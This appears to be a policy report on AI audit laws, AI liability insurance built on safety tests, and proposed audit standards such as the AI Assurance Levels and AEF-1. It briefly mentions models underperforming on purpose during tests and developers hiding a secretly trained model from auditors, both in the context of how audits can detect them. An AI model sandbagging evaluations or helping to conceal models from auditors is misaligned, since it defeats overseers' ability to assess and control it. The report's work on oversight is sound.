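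The developer would probably win under the March 2025 version, because certification was an affirmative defence, a fact that defeats a claim even if everything the claimant alleges is true. The developer would only have to show that the certificate was valid on the day of the flood. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the only exception was for claims of intentional misconduct. The owner would have to argue that ignoring the engineer was intentional misconduct, which is far harder to prove than carelessness.

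A later version replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care. The court would start from that assumption, but the owner could overcome it with the engineer's warning and the narrow scope of the tests. Claimants in negligence cases normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption might have made little difference to an owner with such good evidence. It would have hurt an owner who had no inside documents and hoped a jury would infer carelessness from the accident itself. It would have given the developer little help against a claim that doesn't depend on carelessness, such as strict liability for a defective product.

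By June 2026 the draft no longer included the presumption either, and the Assembly committee's summary of it lists no rule about audits as evidence. The enacted law adds a rule that if an auditor followed a standard identified under the Act when performing an audit, that fact is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The developer could tell the jury about the audit, the owner could reply that it covered only short tasks, and the jury would decide how much it counted. The owner would have a good chance of winning with the engineer's warning in evidence.

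The enacted clause is broader than the presumption in one respect. It applies to lawsuits over the development, modification or use of an AI system, so the water company could also cite the audit if the owner sued it for using the agent. But the clause concerns the fact that an audit took place, and doesn't make the auditor's findings admissible. To prove the agent was safe, a developer might still have to call the auditor as a witness, because courts restrict the use of written statements by people who do not testify.

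The law also leaves unclear which standards count. The agency must identify standards for choosing IVOs, but the law doesn't clearly require it to publish a list of standards for the audits themselves. This uncertainty may not matter much, because the clause probably changes little for most defendants. Courts already tend to treat compliance with an industry's standards as evidence of care, but not as conclusive evidence.

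### Should certification protect a developer?

The best argument for legal protection is that it gives developers a reason to pay for voluntary audits. Without it, a developer with cautious lawyers may decide against an audit that costs money and may produce a written list of deficiencies that a claimant's lawyer can later obtain. McNerney also argued that independent experts can quickly adapt standards to new technology, which courts and legislatures often fail to do.

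The original bill required developers to show "heightened care" to get a certificate, which suggests more than the ordinary care that negligence law requires. The Attorney General could revoke a certifier's designation if a model it had certified caused significant harm, which would have given certifiers a reason not to be lenient.

The Senate committee's analysis objected that immunity gives companies less reason to be careful and makes injured people bear losses they did not cause. It also found the checks on certifiers weak, because the bill set no specific threshold for their independence from the AI industry, let them audit their own independence, and barred the Attorney General from changing their plans. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, estimated that only a handful of organisations were qualified to be certifiers and named itself as one of them. With so few candidates and a duty to designate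 at least one, the Attorney General might have found it hard to reject a weak applicant. Both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the bill.

The critics were right about the complete defence. It would have let a private company, quite possibly chosen by the developer, in effect decide the factory owner's case, and the bill gave the owner no claim against that company if it had been careless. Developers could also have looked for the most lenient certifier, a problem already seen with credit-rating agencies. A presumption would be easier to justify, especially if a developer lost it by withholding information from the auditor. Under that rule, the developer in the flood case would have had to tell the auditor about the engineer's warning to keep its protection.

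The enacted clause avoids these dangers but gives developers little reward for being audited, so demand for audits will have to come from customers, insurers or later laws. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, expects more laws and told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

### The governor's order and the November recommendations

On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom brought forward some, but not all, of the deadlines in both laws through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

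| Step | Date in the statute | Date in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Agency publishes criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Register of AI auditors opens | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Unregistered auditors may no longer do covered audits | 1 January 2029 | Not mentioned |

Auditors should be able to register from December 2027, but registration will be optional for the first 13 months. The register should open a month before the Illinois audit duty begins, which may help developers there find auditors. However, a listing will not prove that an auditor is competent.

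The order also asked the agency to recommend changes to state law by 16 November. The agency had to consider whether large frontier developers should host IVOs on their premises for periodic audits, and whether the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers now write themselves should be independently verified under standards that an IVO considers adequate.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, would give private auditors less control over the standards. Four outside experts advised on it: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The Governor of California announced its main proposals on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.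 According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to the models, and give regulators their unredacted findings. Capability evaluations would then become part of a legal duty, and the state would see results that, under AB 1405, go only to the developer.

The state would also license IVOs and could revoke their licences for a lack of independence or technical skill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report also suggests that officials consider assigning auditors to developers, which would address a weakness that the payment rule leaves open. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep good relationships with AI companies. Auditors would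 have much less reason to worry about offending a developer if they knew the state would choose their next assignment. However, the state would need enough qualified auditors and would have to avoid rewarding those who gave officials the answers they wanted.

None of this is binding unless the legislature acts, and its members could introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on two other parts of the report, incident reporting and the power to shut down dangerous models.

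## Safety tests used to price and grant AI insurance

Some insurers now require test results before they will cover an AI product, and they use the results to set the price. The clearest case is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents owned by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents that meet the standard. An insurer can reward a developer for undergoing an audit with a lower price, or with cover the developer could not otherwise buy, whereas California's new laws offer little reward. A company that gives its insurer a false result can lose its cover, but the evaluator who produced the result may face no penalty.

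### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC launched in July 2025 with a standard, audits against it, and liability cover for harm that AI agents cause (Fortune, 2025). The standard applies to a finished product, such as a customer-service agent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI insurance whose authors include four AIUC employees, states that the standard has no controls for the company that made the underlying model. A certificate for an agent built on GPT-6 Astra would therefore give an insurer no evidence of whether OpenAI had tested Astra properly.

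AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. A consultant's listing, AWS Marketplace's *axigetik*, lists 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. For false statements by an agent, the standard calls for safeguards such as a filter that checks answers against source documents. At least every three months, companies must also have third parties test their agents for harmful outputs, including dangerous advice, bias and deception, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*.

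According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, AIUC's own team first helps the company close any gaps in its policies and safeguards, then attacks the live system to see whether it makes things up, leaks data or misuses its tools. An outside auditor then reviews the evidence and decides whether the company conforms. Sensiba, an auditor with provisional accreditation, says the review has to include production code, configuration and logs.

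An AIUC-1 certificate is valid for 12 months, and the company must pass technical tests every quarter to keep it. *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide from Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, found no published procedure for an agent that fails one of these tests. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. The January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added a large set for voice agents, so two valid certificates may reflect different rules.

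Buyers need to check what a certificate covers. Security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", and that the company seeking certification chooses which agent to certify and with which tools and data. If a company certifies an agent that can only look up orders and later lets it issue refunds, the tests will not have covered mistaken refunds, which cost more than mistaken lookups. Zeltser also advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

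### From certificate to policy

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to buy insurance backed by an AIUC-1 certificate. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. In its announcement, the company presents the tests as proof that the agents are robust, but does not say how many they failed.

Insurance Journal (2025) reported that AIUC ties the price and availability of cover directly to audit results and offers better terms for safer systems. AIUC claims its policies cover losses of up to $50 million and are backed by leading insurers, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*.

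Mindgard cites media reports that AIUC works as a managing general agent, a firm that designs policies, sets prices and commits an insurer to the risk in return for commission. The insurer, or carrier, issues the policy and pays the claims. AIUC is apparently not a licensed insurer itself, and Mindgard names Beazley as one of its carriers.

### AIUC's conflicts of interest

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and arranges the insurance. Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they have reason to be strict because losses on certified agents would hurt their own insurance business.

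The founders' reply is sound for an insurer that pays its own claims, but weaker for AIUC. AIUC earns commission on every policy and may also earn a bonus when claims are low, according to Mindgard. The commission rewards it for selling more policies, even if some of the agents they cover are unsafe. Only the bonus and the risk that the carrier will end the arrangement give AIUC a reason to be strict, so the strength of the founders' argument depends on the size of the bonus.

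Even a strict insurer has little financial reason to test for harms its policy does not cover. If a policy excludes discrimination claims, the insurer loses nothing when a certified agent discriminates against some customers. A hospital or bank that sees the certificate may still assume that somebody had a financial stake in checking for discrimination.

AIUC also helps companies fix their safeguards and then tests the result, so it may be reviewing its own work. California's AB 1405 bars such self-review, but most AIUC-1 audits probably fall outside it because state law does not require the standard. The outside auditor provides some protection. Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited, describes itself as an independent assessor, not a consultant. But the company being audited picks its auditor, and an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

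These conflicts matter less to the carrier than to other readers of the certificate. The carrier knows how it pays AIUC, can ask for the raw results, and will find out from its claims whether the tests were too easy. A business deciding whether to use the agent may see only the certificate.

### Munich Re and Armilla

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has been assessing AI models for its own purposes for much longer. *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022) reports that the company launched its aiSure policy at the end of 2018 and at first found few buyers. In one example from Munich Re, a bank wants to use AI to value properties before it grants mortgages. Munich Re reviews the model, then covers the bank's losses from mistakes that a human valuer would not have made.

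Slides published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023), an American actuaries' association, outline how an insurer can carry out such a review. The insurer first examines how the developer defined the problem, prepared the data, trained the model and plans to monitor it, then studies data on the model's performance. The insurance covers errors above the expected rate. For example, if the review suggests the model will badly overvalue 4% of properties, the policy might pay only for errors above that rate.

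This arrangement avoids AIUC's main conflict, because Munich Re loses money if its review is too generous. It also produces no certificate for outsiders to misread. But it works best where errors are common, small and easy to count, and Munich Re describes the cover as suited to frequent, low-severity events. The bank can estimate how often its valuations are wrong by comparing them with later sale prices. A company can't use past results to estimate how often its agent will leak an entire customer database if that has never happened.

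Armilla, a Canadian company, also sells cover for rarer losses. Its liability policy covers wrong decisions by AI agents and their failures to pass a case to a human, according to Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*. Beinsure reports a limit of $25 million per customer. Armilla writes policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, so other companies bear most of the risk, as with AIUC.

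### What 0 failures in 300 tests is worth

Trout and colleagues propose a pricing formula that starts with expected loss, which is the cost of a failure multiplied by its probability in each use and by the number of uses. The insurer then adjusts for the system's features, its industry and the chance that many customers will have failures at once, and adds a margin. Tests under normal conditions help estimate the probability of failure, while deliberate attacks show how bad a failure could be.

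Suppose an online shop wants to insure an agent that handles refund requests. An evaluator tests the agent on 300 requests, and it makes no mistakes. The insurer can be 95% confident that the agent's failure rate is at most about 1%, but not that it is zero. If the true failure rate were *p*, the probability of 300 successes in a row would be (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%.

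The shop expects 10,000 similar requests a year, and each failure costs $500. At the upper bound, the agent would fail 100 times a year and lose the shop $50,000. If the insurer wants a fifth of the premium for costs and profit, it would charge $50,000 ÷ 0.8, or $62,500.

This price is cautious. After this test, an insurer that began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would estimate a rate of 1 in 302 and an expected loss of about $16,600. More tests would narrow the gap between this estimate and the price. With no failures in 3,000 requests, the upper bound would fall to 0.1% and the expected loss at that bound to $5,000, so a developer with a reliable agent has a good financial reason to pay for a larger test.

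The calculation assumes that the 300 requests are a random sample of what customers will ask. Suppose the evaluator used only simple requests, while a tenth of the shop's real customers dispute a charge, write in another language or ask about three orders at once. If the agent fails on 30% of these harder requests and none of the rest, its true failure rate is 3%. Its 300 failures a year will cost $150,000, more than twice the premium.

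Bad luck would be a very unlikely explanation for such a result, since an agent with a 3% failure rate would pass all 300 randomly chosen requests only about once in 9,300 attempts. Adding another 3,000 simple requests wouldn't help, because the agent would pass those too and the insurer would become more confident in the wrong number. The evaluator needs to draw the test cases from real conversations, or at least state in the report how the test cases differ from them.

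This is a problem for certificates like the one ElevenLabs obtained. If its agents had passed all 5,835 tests and each test were an independent sample of real use, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.05%. But the tests are simulated attacks, and most customers don't attack a voice agent. To calculate a yearly loss from the results, an insurer would also have to estimate how many attacks the agent will face. Mindgard adds that many of AIUC's test scenarios are variations on the same kind of attack. Such tests give an insurer much less information than the same number of distinct attacks would.

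Fixing an agent between tests creates a similar problem. If the shop corrects the 12 requests its agent failed and the evaluator repeats the same 300, a perfect score shows that the corrections worked, but not that the failure rate on new requests is below 1%. To show that, the evaluator needs 300 requests that the developer has not seen.

### When 200 customers use the same model

The insurer now covers 200 similar shops. If each agent fails independently at a rate of 1%, claims should total about $10 million a year and will rarely differ from that by more than $200,000. Premiums bring in $12.5 million, which is enough to cover the claims.

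If all 200 agents run on the same model, their failures may not be independent. Suppose they almost never fail for nine years, but in the tenth the model's developer releases a faulty update and every agent fails on 10% of requests. The average failure rate over the decade is still about 1%, but nearly all the losses come in one year.

| Situation | Yearly failure rate | Loss per shop | Loss for 200 shops |
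|---|---|---|---|
| Agents fail independently at the tested bound | 1% | $50,000 | $10 million |
| The test missed the harder requests | 3% | $150,000 | $30 million |
| Faulty update to the shared model | 10% | $500,000 | $100 million |

The bad year costs eight times the premiums the insurer collected. Tests in a normal year can't detect the fault, because the faulty update doesn't exist yet. The problem in the second row can also affect every shop at once. If one evaluator uses the same 300 simple requests for all 200 agents, the insurer will undercharge every customer for the same reason. The actuary who signs off on the insurer's reserves would have to allow for both possibilities.

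Trout and colleagues report that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply more than 80% of the models that businesses buy access to. This concentration is less risky than it looks, because each company offers several models and many businesses keep a second supplier as a backup. But a backup helps much less when a model gives wrong answers than when it goes offline, because the business may not notice that it needs to switch.

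### AI exclusions since 2025

Insurers have responded to these uncertainties partly by refusing to cover AI. As of March 2026, more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents was in ordinary policies that do not mention AI, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers never charged for this risk, and many are now adding exclusions, which are clauses that remove a type of loss from a policy's coverage.

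The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, filed forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026. W.R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own. State regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms so far, although insurers do not have to use the exclusions once they are approved.

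The Insurance Services Office's definition includes any system that learns from data and can create content or responses, so it applies equally to a tool that drafts emails and an agent that moves money. A company whose liability policy contains this exclusion has to find separate cover for both, probably from a specialist such as AIUC or Armilla. The exclusions therefore give companies a reason, independent of safety law, to have their systems tested.

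Specialist insurers also limit what they will pay when the underlying model is at fault. Trout and colleagues recommend that these insurers exclude such losses for now. In the example of the 200 shops, the exclusion would protect the insurer from the $100 million year, but the shops would bear the losses. A shop owner who bought the policy because the agent had passed its tests might not realise that the policy excludes the worst case.

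Such an exclusion is also hard to apply. When a shop's AI agent promises a customer a refund the shop does not offer, the mistake may come from the model, the shop's instructions or an outdated document the agent consulted. To find out which, the insurer may have to run the same request on the model without those instructions and documents. If nobody kept logs, the insurer has little evidence beyond the shop's own account. The record-keeping that a standard such as AIUC-1 requires could therefore matter more in a claim dispute than the test score does.

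### Whether test results predict claims

An insurer that sets prices by test results assumes that agents with better scores cause fewer or smaller losses. This is plausible, but insurers have not yet established it. Trout and colleagues, who favour test-based pricing, expect an early stage of frequent, labour-intensive audits to show insurers which evaluation methods best predict claims and which safeguards reduce them. They also say data on the cost of AI incidents are scarce.

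Cyber insurers also test their customers' defences. The quarter of these insurers with the lowest loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) consistently did much better than the market, and the gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened from 53 to 74 percentage points when ransomware attacks surged in 2020. Trout and colleagues see this as an encouraging sign that careful selection of customers and security requirements work.

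The comparison is weaker than it looks because ranking insurers by their loss ratios guarantees a gap between the top and bottom quarters, even if luck explains all of it. A surge in large claims would also widen the gap. Testing the theory would require ranking insurers by how carefully they check their customers and then comparing their losses. Trout and colleagues also cite a German survey in which insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. But companies that buy cyber insurance may already have been more careful.

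For AI, the most useful study would compare claims per 10,000 uses among agents in the same industry with different scores on the same test. AIUC is well placed to do this because it has both the scores and a stake in the claims. The study would need the scores themselves, because certification doesn't distinguish between agents that all passed. It would also have to be quick, because a score from early 2026 may be a poor guide to an agent that has since switched to a new model.

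### What an applicant must tell its insurer

When a company gives an insurer a test result, it makes what lawyers call a representation, a statement the insurer relies on when deciding whether to accept the risk. The company is responsible for that statement even if someone else ran the test.

Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, a business must also disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to alert a careful insurer that it should ask more. A circumstance is material if it would influence a careful insurer's decision on whether to offer cover, or on what terms. Suppose the online shop ran a second test on real conversations, and the agent failed 9 of 300. The shop has to disclose this as well as the perfect score, even if its directors never saw the second test, if a reasonable search would have found it. It also can't just include the result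 somewhere in a huge file of raw logs, because the Act requires disclosure to be reasonably clear and accessible.

In most US states, an applicant for ordinary business insurance must answer questions truthfully but generally does not have to volunteer facts, unless withholding them would be fraudulent. But California's Insurance Code requires each side to disclose, in good faith, material facts that the other cannot find out. An American insurer should therefore ask for the results of every test of the agent in the past year. If it asks only for the latest result, a developer can repeat the test until the agent passes and submit only that result.

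In the UK, the penalty depends on fault. If the shop hid the second test deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can cancel the policy from the start, refuse all claims and keep the premium. If the shop was merely careless, the penalty depends on what the insurer would have done had it known about the test. If it would have refused cover, it can still cancel the policy but must return the premium. If it would have charged more, it can reduce each claim in proportion to the premium it undercharged. With an expected loss of $150,000, the insurer would have charged $187,500 instead of $62,500, so it has to pay only a third of each claim, or $100,000 on a $300,000 claim.

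US law often offers fewer options between paying a claim in full and paying nothing. The usual remedy is rescission, which cancels the policy from the start. California allows it even when the concealment was unintentional. Illinois allows it only if the false statement appears in the policy or the written application and was either intended to deceive or material to the risk.

In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, in federal court in Illinois after a ransomware attack. The company had stated in its application for cyber insurance that it used multi-factor authentication, a login check that requires more than a password. Travelers alleged that the company had used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to rescind the policy before the court decided the case. An AI company could lose its cover in a similar way if it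 stated that a human approves every large refund, but only the version it sent for testing had this safeguard.

AIUC's double role gives applicants some protection. Under the UK Act, applicants need not disclose what the insurer already knows, which includes what its underwriting agents know. US courts also generally attribute an agent's knowledge to the insurer it represents. If AIUC ran a test and then arranged the cover, the carrier would have little basis for claiming that the applicant concealed the result. The applicant would still be responsible for anything false it told AIUC, such as which version its customers use.

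### Warranties and lapsed certificates

The duty of disclosure generally ends when the two sides agree the contract, and begins again at renewal. If the shop moves its agent to an untested model three months later, it has not misrepresented anything. An insurer that wants to control such changes has to write them into the policy, often as a warranty, a promise that a fact is true or will remain true. (Armilla has also sold a "warranty" in the everyday sense, a guarantee of a product's performance, which is a different kind of contract.)

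A policy could include a warranty that the company will keep its AIUC-1 certificate and complete every quarterly test. Trout and colleagues think an insurer could refuse a claim if the certificate has lapsed, and note that lapsed security certificates already cause disputes in cyber insurance.

Suppose the shop skips its April test, suffers a loss in May and passes a late test in June. Under the old English rule, the breach would have ended the insurer's liability permanently, even for a July loss unrelated to the missed test. Under the 2015 Act, the breach only suspends the cover, so the insurer can refuse the May claim but must pay the July one. The shop may also recover the May loss if it shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of that loss. It might succeed if the missed test checked for offensive language and the May loss resulted from the theft of a laptop containing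 customer records. Businesses can agree to stricter terms if the insurer makes them clear. In New York, a breach of warranty defeats a claim only if it materially increased the risk of a loss that the policy covers.

A failed test is harder to deal with than a skipped one because AIUC has not published a procedure for failures. The company should ask for a clause stating whether cover continues after a failure and how long it has to fix the problem. Without such a clause, an honest developer has a reason to avoid difficult tests.

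### The applicant's liability and the evaluator's

An evaluator can also make the mistake. Suppose the shop commissioned only one test, and the evaluator's faulty scoring program recorded nine failures as successes. The shop reports the resulting perfect score to its insurer in good faith.

The shop's wording could determine who bears the loss. If it wrote "our agent made no mistakes in 300 tests", the statement is false, and under UK law the insurer could reduce the $300,000 claim to $100,000 even though the shop did nothing wrong. If it wrote "the evaluator reported no mistakes in 300 tests" and attached the report, the statement is true, and the insurer would have a much weaker case. A court might still find that the shop had adopted the figure as its own, particularly if the shop had reason to doubt the figure.

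The evaluator made no representation to the insurer unless it sent the insurer the report or agreed that the insurer could rely on it. Its main liability is to the shop, under their contract. If that contract limits damages to the evaluator's $20,000 fee, the shop could lose $200,000 of its claim and recover only $20,000 from the evaluator. The shop's policy doesn't protect the evaluator, so a careful evaluator would buy its own professional liability insurance.

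An insurer that pays the full claim can usually take over the shop's rights against the evaluator, but the same $20,000 limit would apply. To recover more, the insurer would need its own claim against the evaluator, and whether it has one depends on rules that courts developed mainly in cases about accountants.

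## Proposed standards for AI evaluation and audit reports

An insurer that sues an evaluator over a careless test has to show what a careful evaluator would have done. In a dispute over an accountant's assurance report, a court can look to ISAE 3000. AI evaluators have no settled equivalent, but researchers, testing organisations and governments have proposed several standards that could partly serve that purpose. These could also help define the "best practices" that Illinois will require auditors to follow, and what California's similar rule on industry standards requires. The most detailed proposal, the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, sets out how much time and access an auditor needs to support a conclusion about a whole company. Like the others, it doesn't settle how good a test of a dangerous capability has to be.

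### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues first point out that an accurate audit of one part of a company can mislead readers who take it as a judgement on the whole. An audit of a well-controlled public chatbot, for example, reveals little about an internal research model with wider permissions. The company may also loosen a filter after the test, or combine safeguards that each work on their own in an agent that gets around them. It may protect its public product well but leave the model itself easy to steal.

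They therefore want auditors to study a company's models, its computing hardware and its decision-making together. An AI Assurance Level (AAL) indicates how confident an auditor can be in the resulting conclusion. It does not measure safety, so an auditor could conclude at a high AAL that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | Scope | Deception it is meant to withstand |
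|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | One AI system and the decisions about it | None; the auditor largely trusts what the company says |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of test logs, unredacted safety arguments, decision records and staff interviews | One or more systems and wider company practices | Selective reporting of good results, but not long-running concealment or sophisticated fraud |
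| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, internal safety communications, and anything else the auditor asks to see | The whole company | Most concealment, but not compromised monitoring equipment or collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As above, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | The whole company, including its hardware | Determined, well-funded deception, except by completely new methods |

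Suppose a developer secretly trains a second, more dangerous model for its own use. An auditor at AAL-1 would test the released model and probably never learn about the other one. At AAL-2, the auditor would see some of the company's computing records but would assume the company was not deceiving it. An AAL-3 auditor would compare detailed computing records with the known training runs and should find a large hidden run. If the company had forged those records, only an AAL-4 audit, which also checks the hardware, would be likely to expose the deception.

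The levels also differ in how the auditor tests the company's claims. At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities. It might report that, in three weeks, it found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats a sample of the company's internal tests, looks for deliberate underperformance, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. It could then confirm that the company had followed its own release rules.

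These levels are more informative than the word "audit" alone, but they mainly describe what an auditor can see and for how long. An auditor with years of unrestricted access could still rely on a pathogen quiz that tests only textbook facts. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check that tests measure what they are meant to, but concede that there are no sufficiently detailed, universally accepted audit criteria for frontier AI.

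### Why AAL-1 is the baseline and AAL-2 the near-term goal

The reasons for these two recommendations are largely practical. Evaluators can already work at AAL-1, and some had done so in pilots before the proposal appeared in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000. The work gives outsiders evidence that does not come only from the developer, but its conclusions soon go out of date and reveal little about the rest of the company. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that work at this level would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

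At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves, so they can catch a company that followed its policy on paper but not in practice. Brundage and colleagues recommended this level for the most advanced developers. They expected it to become feasible by mid-2026 if the field invested in standard methods and better protection for trade secrets. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible.

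Access is probably a bigger obstacle to AAL-2 than money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that AAL-2 would cost $1 million or more, and $1 million is no more than California's maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors show how hard access is to get. Apollo Research's four months inside the company are long enough for AAL-2, but Apollo can't freely publish what employees tell it. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it needs either a formal attestation from OpenAI or independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

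OpenAI acknowledged that METR's new assessment will also be narrower than the one METR proposed in October, in a footnote cited in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Both projects may produce valuable evidence about alignment, but an insurer should not treat either as an AAL-2 audit of OpenAI as a company.

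### Independence, reports and corrections

Under the proposal, a lead auditor could not directly own shares in the developer. Other team members could if they disclosed them, because many experts in frontier AI own such shares and a complete ban might leave too few auditors. Firms would have to keep audits separate from consulting, and people who moved between a developer and an auditor would face a waiting period.

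Firms should also avoid depending on one client for too much of their income. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. There are few frontier developers, and a firm with four clients paying equal fees would get 25% of its fees from each, exceeding both limits. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI auditors may need a higher limit. This would make the work possible but leave auditors partly dependent on individual clients.

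They also recommend that payment not depend on the results, but recognise that an auditor may still soften a report in the hope of being hired again. To address this, they would prefer that audited companies not pay auditors directly, and would require this at AAL-3. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggested to Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments pool money for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. A pool would weaken each developer's influence over its auditor only if developers could not choose who received the money.

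The audit report would contain:

- the scope, with any exclusions and the reasons for them, such as a refusal of access;
- the assurance level;
- the auditor's conclusions and reservations;
- the reasoning, in enough detail for another auditor with the same access to repeat the main steps;
- recommendations for fixing any problems;
- supporting documents, as far as confidentiality allows.

The company's board and relevant executives would receive the full report, as would regulators in some cases. The public would get a summary and a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. This would be a useful addition to the Illinois Act, which gives auditors no right to make such a statement.

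The proposal gives the company set opportunities to correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions. If the auditor writes that staff ran a hacking test twice when the logs show five runs, the company should be able to correct the number. If it thinks the word "inadequate" is too harsh, it can object. The auditor would record the objection and, where appropriate, include it in the final report with a reply. Disagreements that the company and auditor could not resolve would go to a process such as arbitration.

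Readers could then see some of the company's influence on the report. In METR's August report, they can't tell which passages changed after OpenAI's comments.

If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor should assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable, so the developer would have less to gain by withholding it. A favourable conclusion would lapse or drop to a lower level after a material change, such as a new model or a weaker filter. But there is no agreed threshold for what counts as material, so an auditor and a developer could easily disagree about whether a report was still valid.

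### AEF-1 and the evaluators' letter

AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the working conditions an evaluator needs to produce a careful report. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, an event page for the forum's public launch, describes the forum as a network of independent evaluation organisations that work in the public interest.

SecureBio, one of the groups that tested GPT-6 Astra, helped write AEF-1 and has adopted it. SecureBio describes how it meets the standard under five headings:

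- **Access and resources:** it asks for versions of the model without safety filters, and reports publicly if its access was insufficient.
- **Conflicts of interest:** it accepts no payment that depends on results, and discloses whether it received funding.
- **Freedom of analysis:** it chooses its methods and controls the interpretation and text of its own reports.
- **Transparency:** it discloses the tests, settings, results and model versions.
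- **Sensitive information:** developers can identify trade secrets for removal, but cannot use redactions to hide poor performance or other unfavourable findings.

SecureBio also has its own practices beyond AEF-1. It keeps some tasks private to check whether a model does suspiciously well on tasks that others may have seen, and it publishes corrections when it finds errors. These practices help with accuracy, whereas much of AEF-1 concerns independence and disclosure.

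AEF-1 binds only the evaluators that adopt it, and developers still control access to their models. As of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published. However, it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

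If the developer must approve the report, the evaluator does not control the text as SecureBio's practices require. The evaluator could still accept the contract, but would struggle to claim that it followed AEF-1. The standard therefore helps evaluators negotiate, because they can refuse bad terms by pointing to a public commitment. It helps less if the developer can easily hire someone who has made no such commitment.

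More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators asked developers to accept similar conditions in an open letter in September 2026. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they urged the leading companies to use evaluators who have full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also wanted each company to give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff. A developer would then find it harder to hide a bad result by dismissing one group.

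The letter has no legal force, and its demand for equal access raises security concerns because an evaluator with an employee's access could leak model secrets or take them to a competitor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that contracts protect the developer through measures such as company-managed devices, limited access and activity logs. It also warns that too much control over evaluators' notes or records could undermine their independence. The limits on note-taking that Illinois allows carry the same risk.

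### STREAM, ISO/IEC 42006 and government guidance

A reader needs certain details to judge a test, whoever ran it. McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM in 2025 to improve how developers report tests of AI models for chemical and biological risks in documents such as system cards. It covers what a test measures, how the evaluator ran it and how the results affected the developer's decisions. STREAM is voluntary, but outsiders can check any published report against it, even if the developer never agreed to follow it.

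Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes a shorter list of disclosures for evaluations in general: the purpose of the measurement, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflicts of interest. An evaluator who tested a shop's refund agent only on simple requests could satisfy this list by disclosing that fact. Disclosure would not improve the test, but the insurer would know not to base its price on the result.

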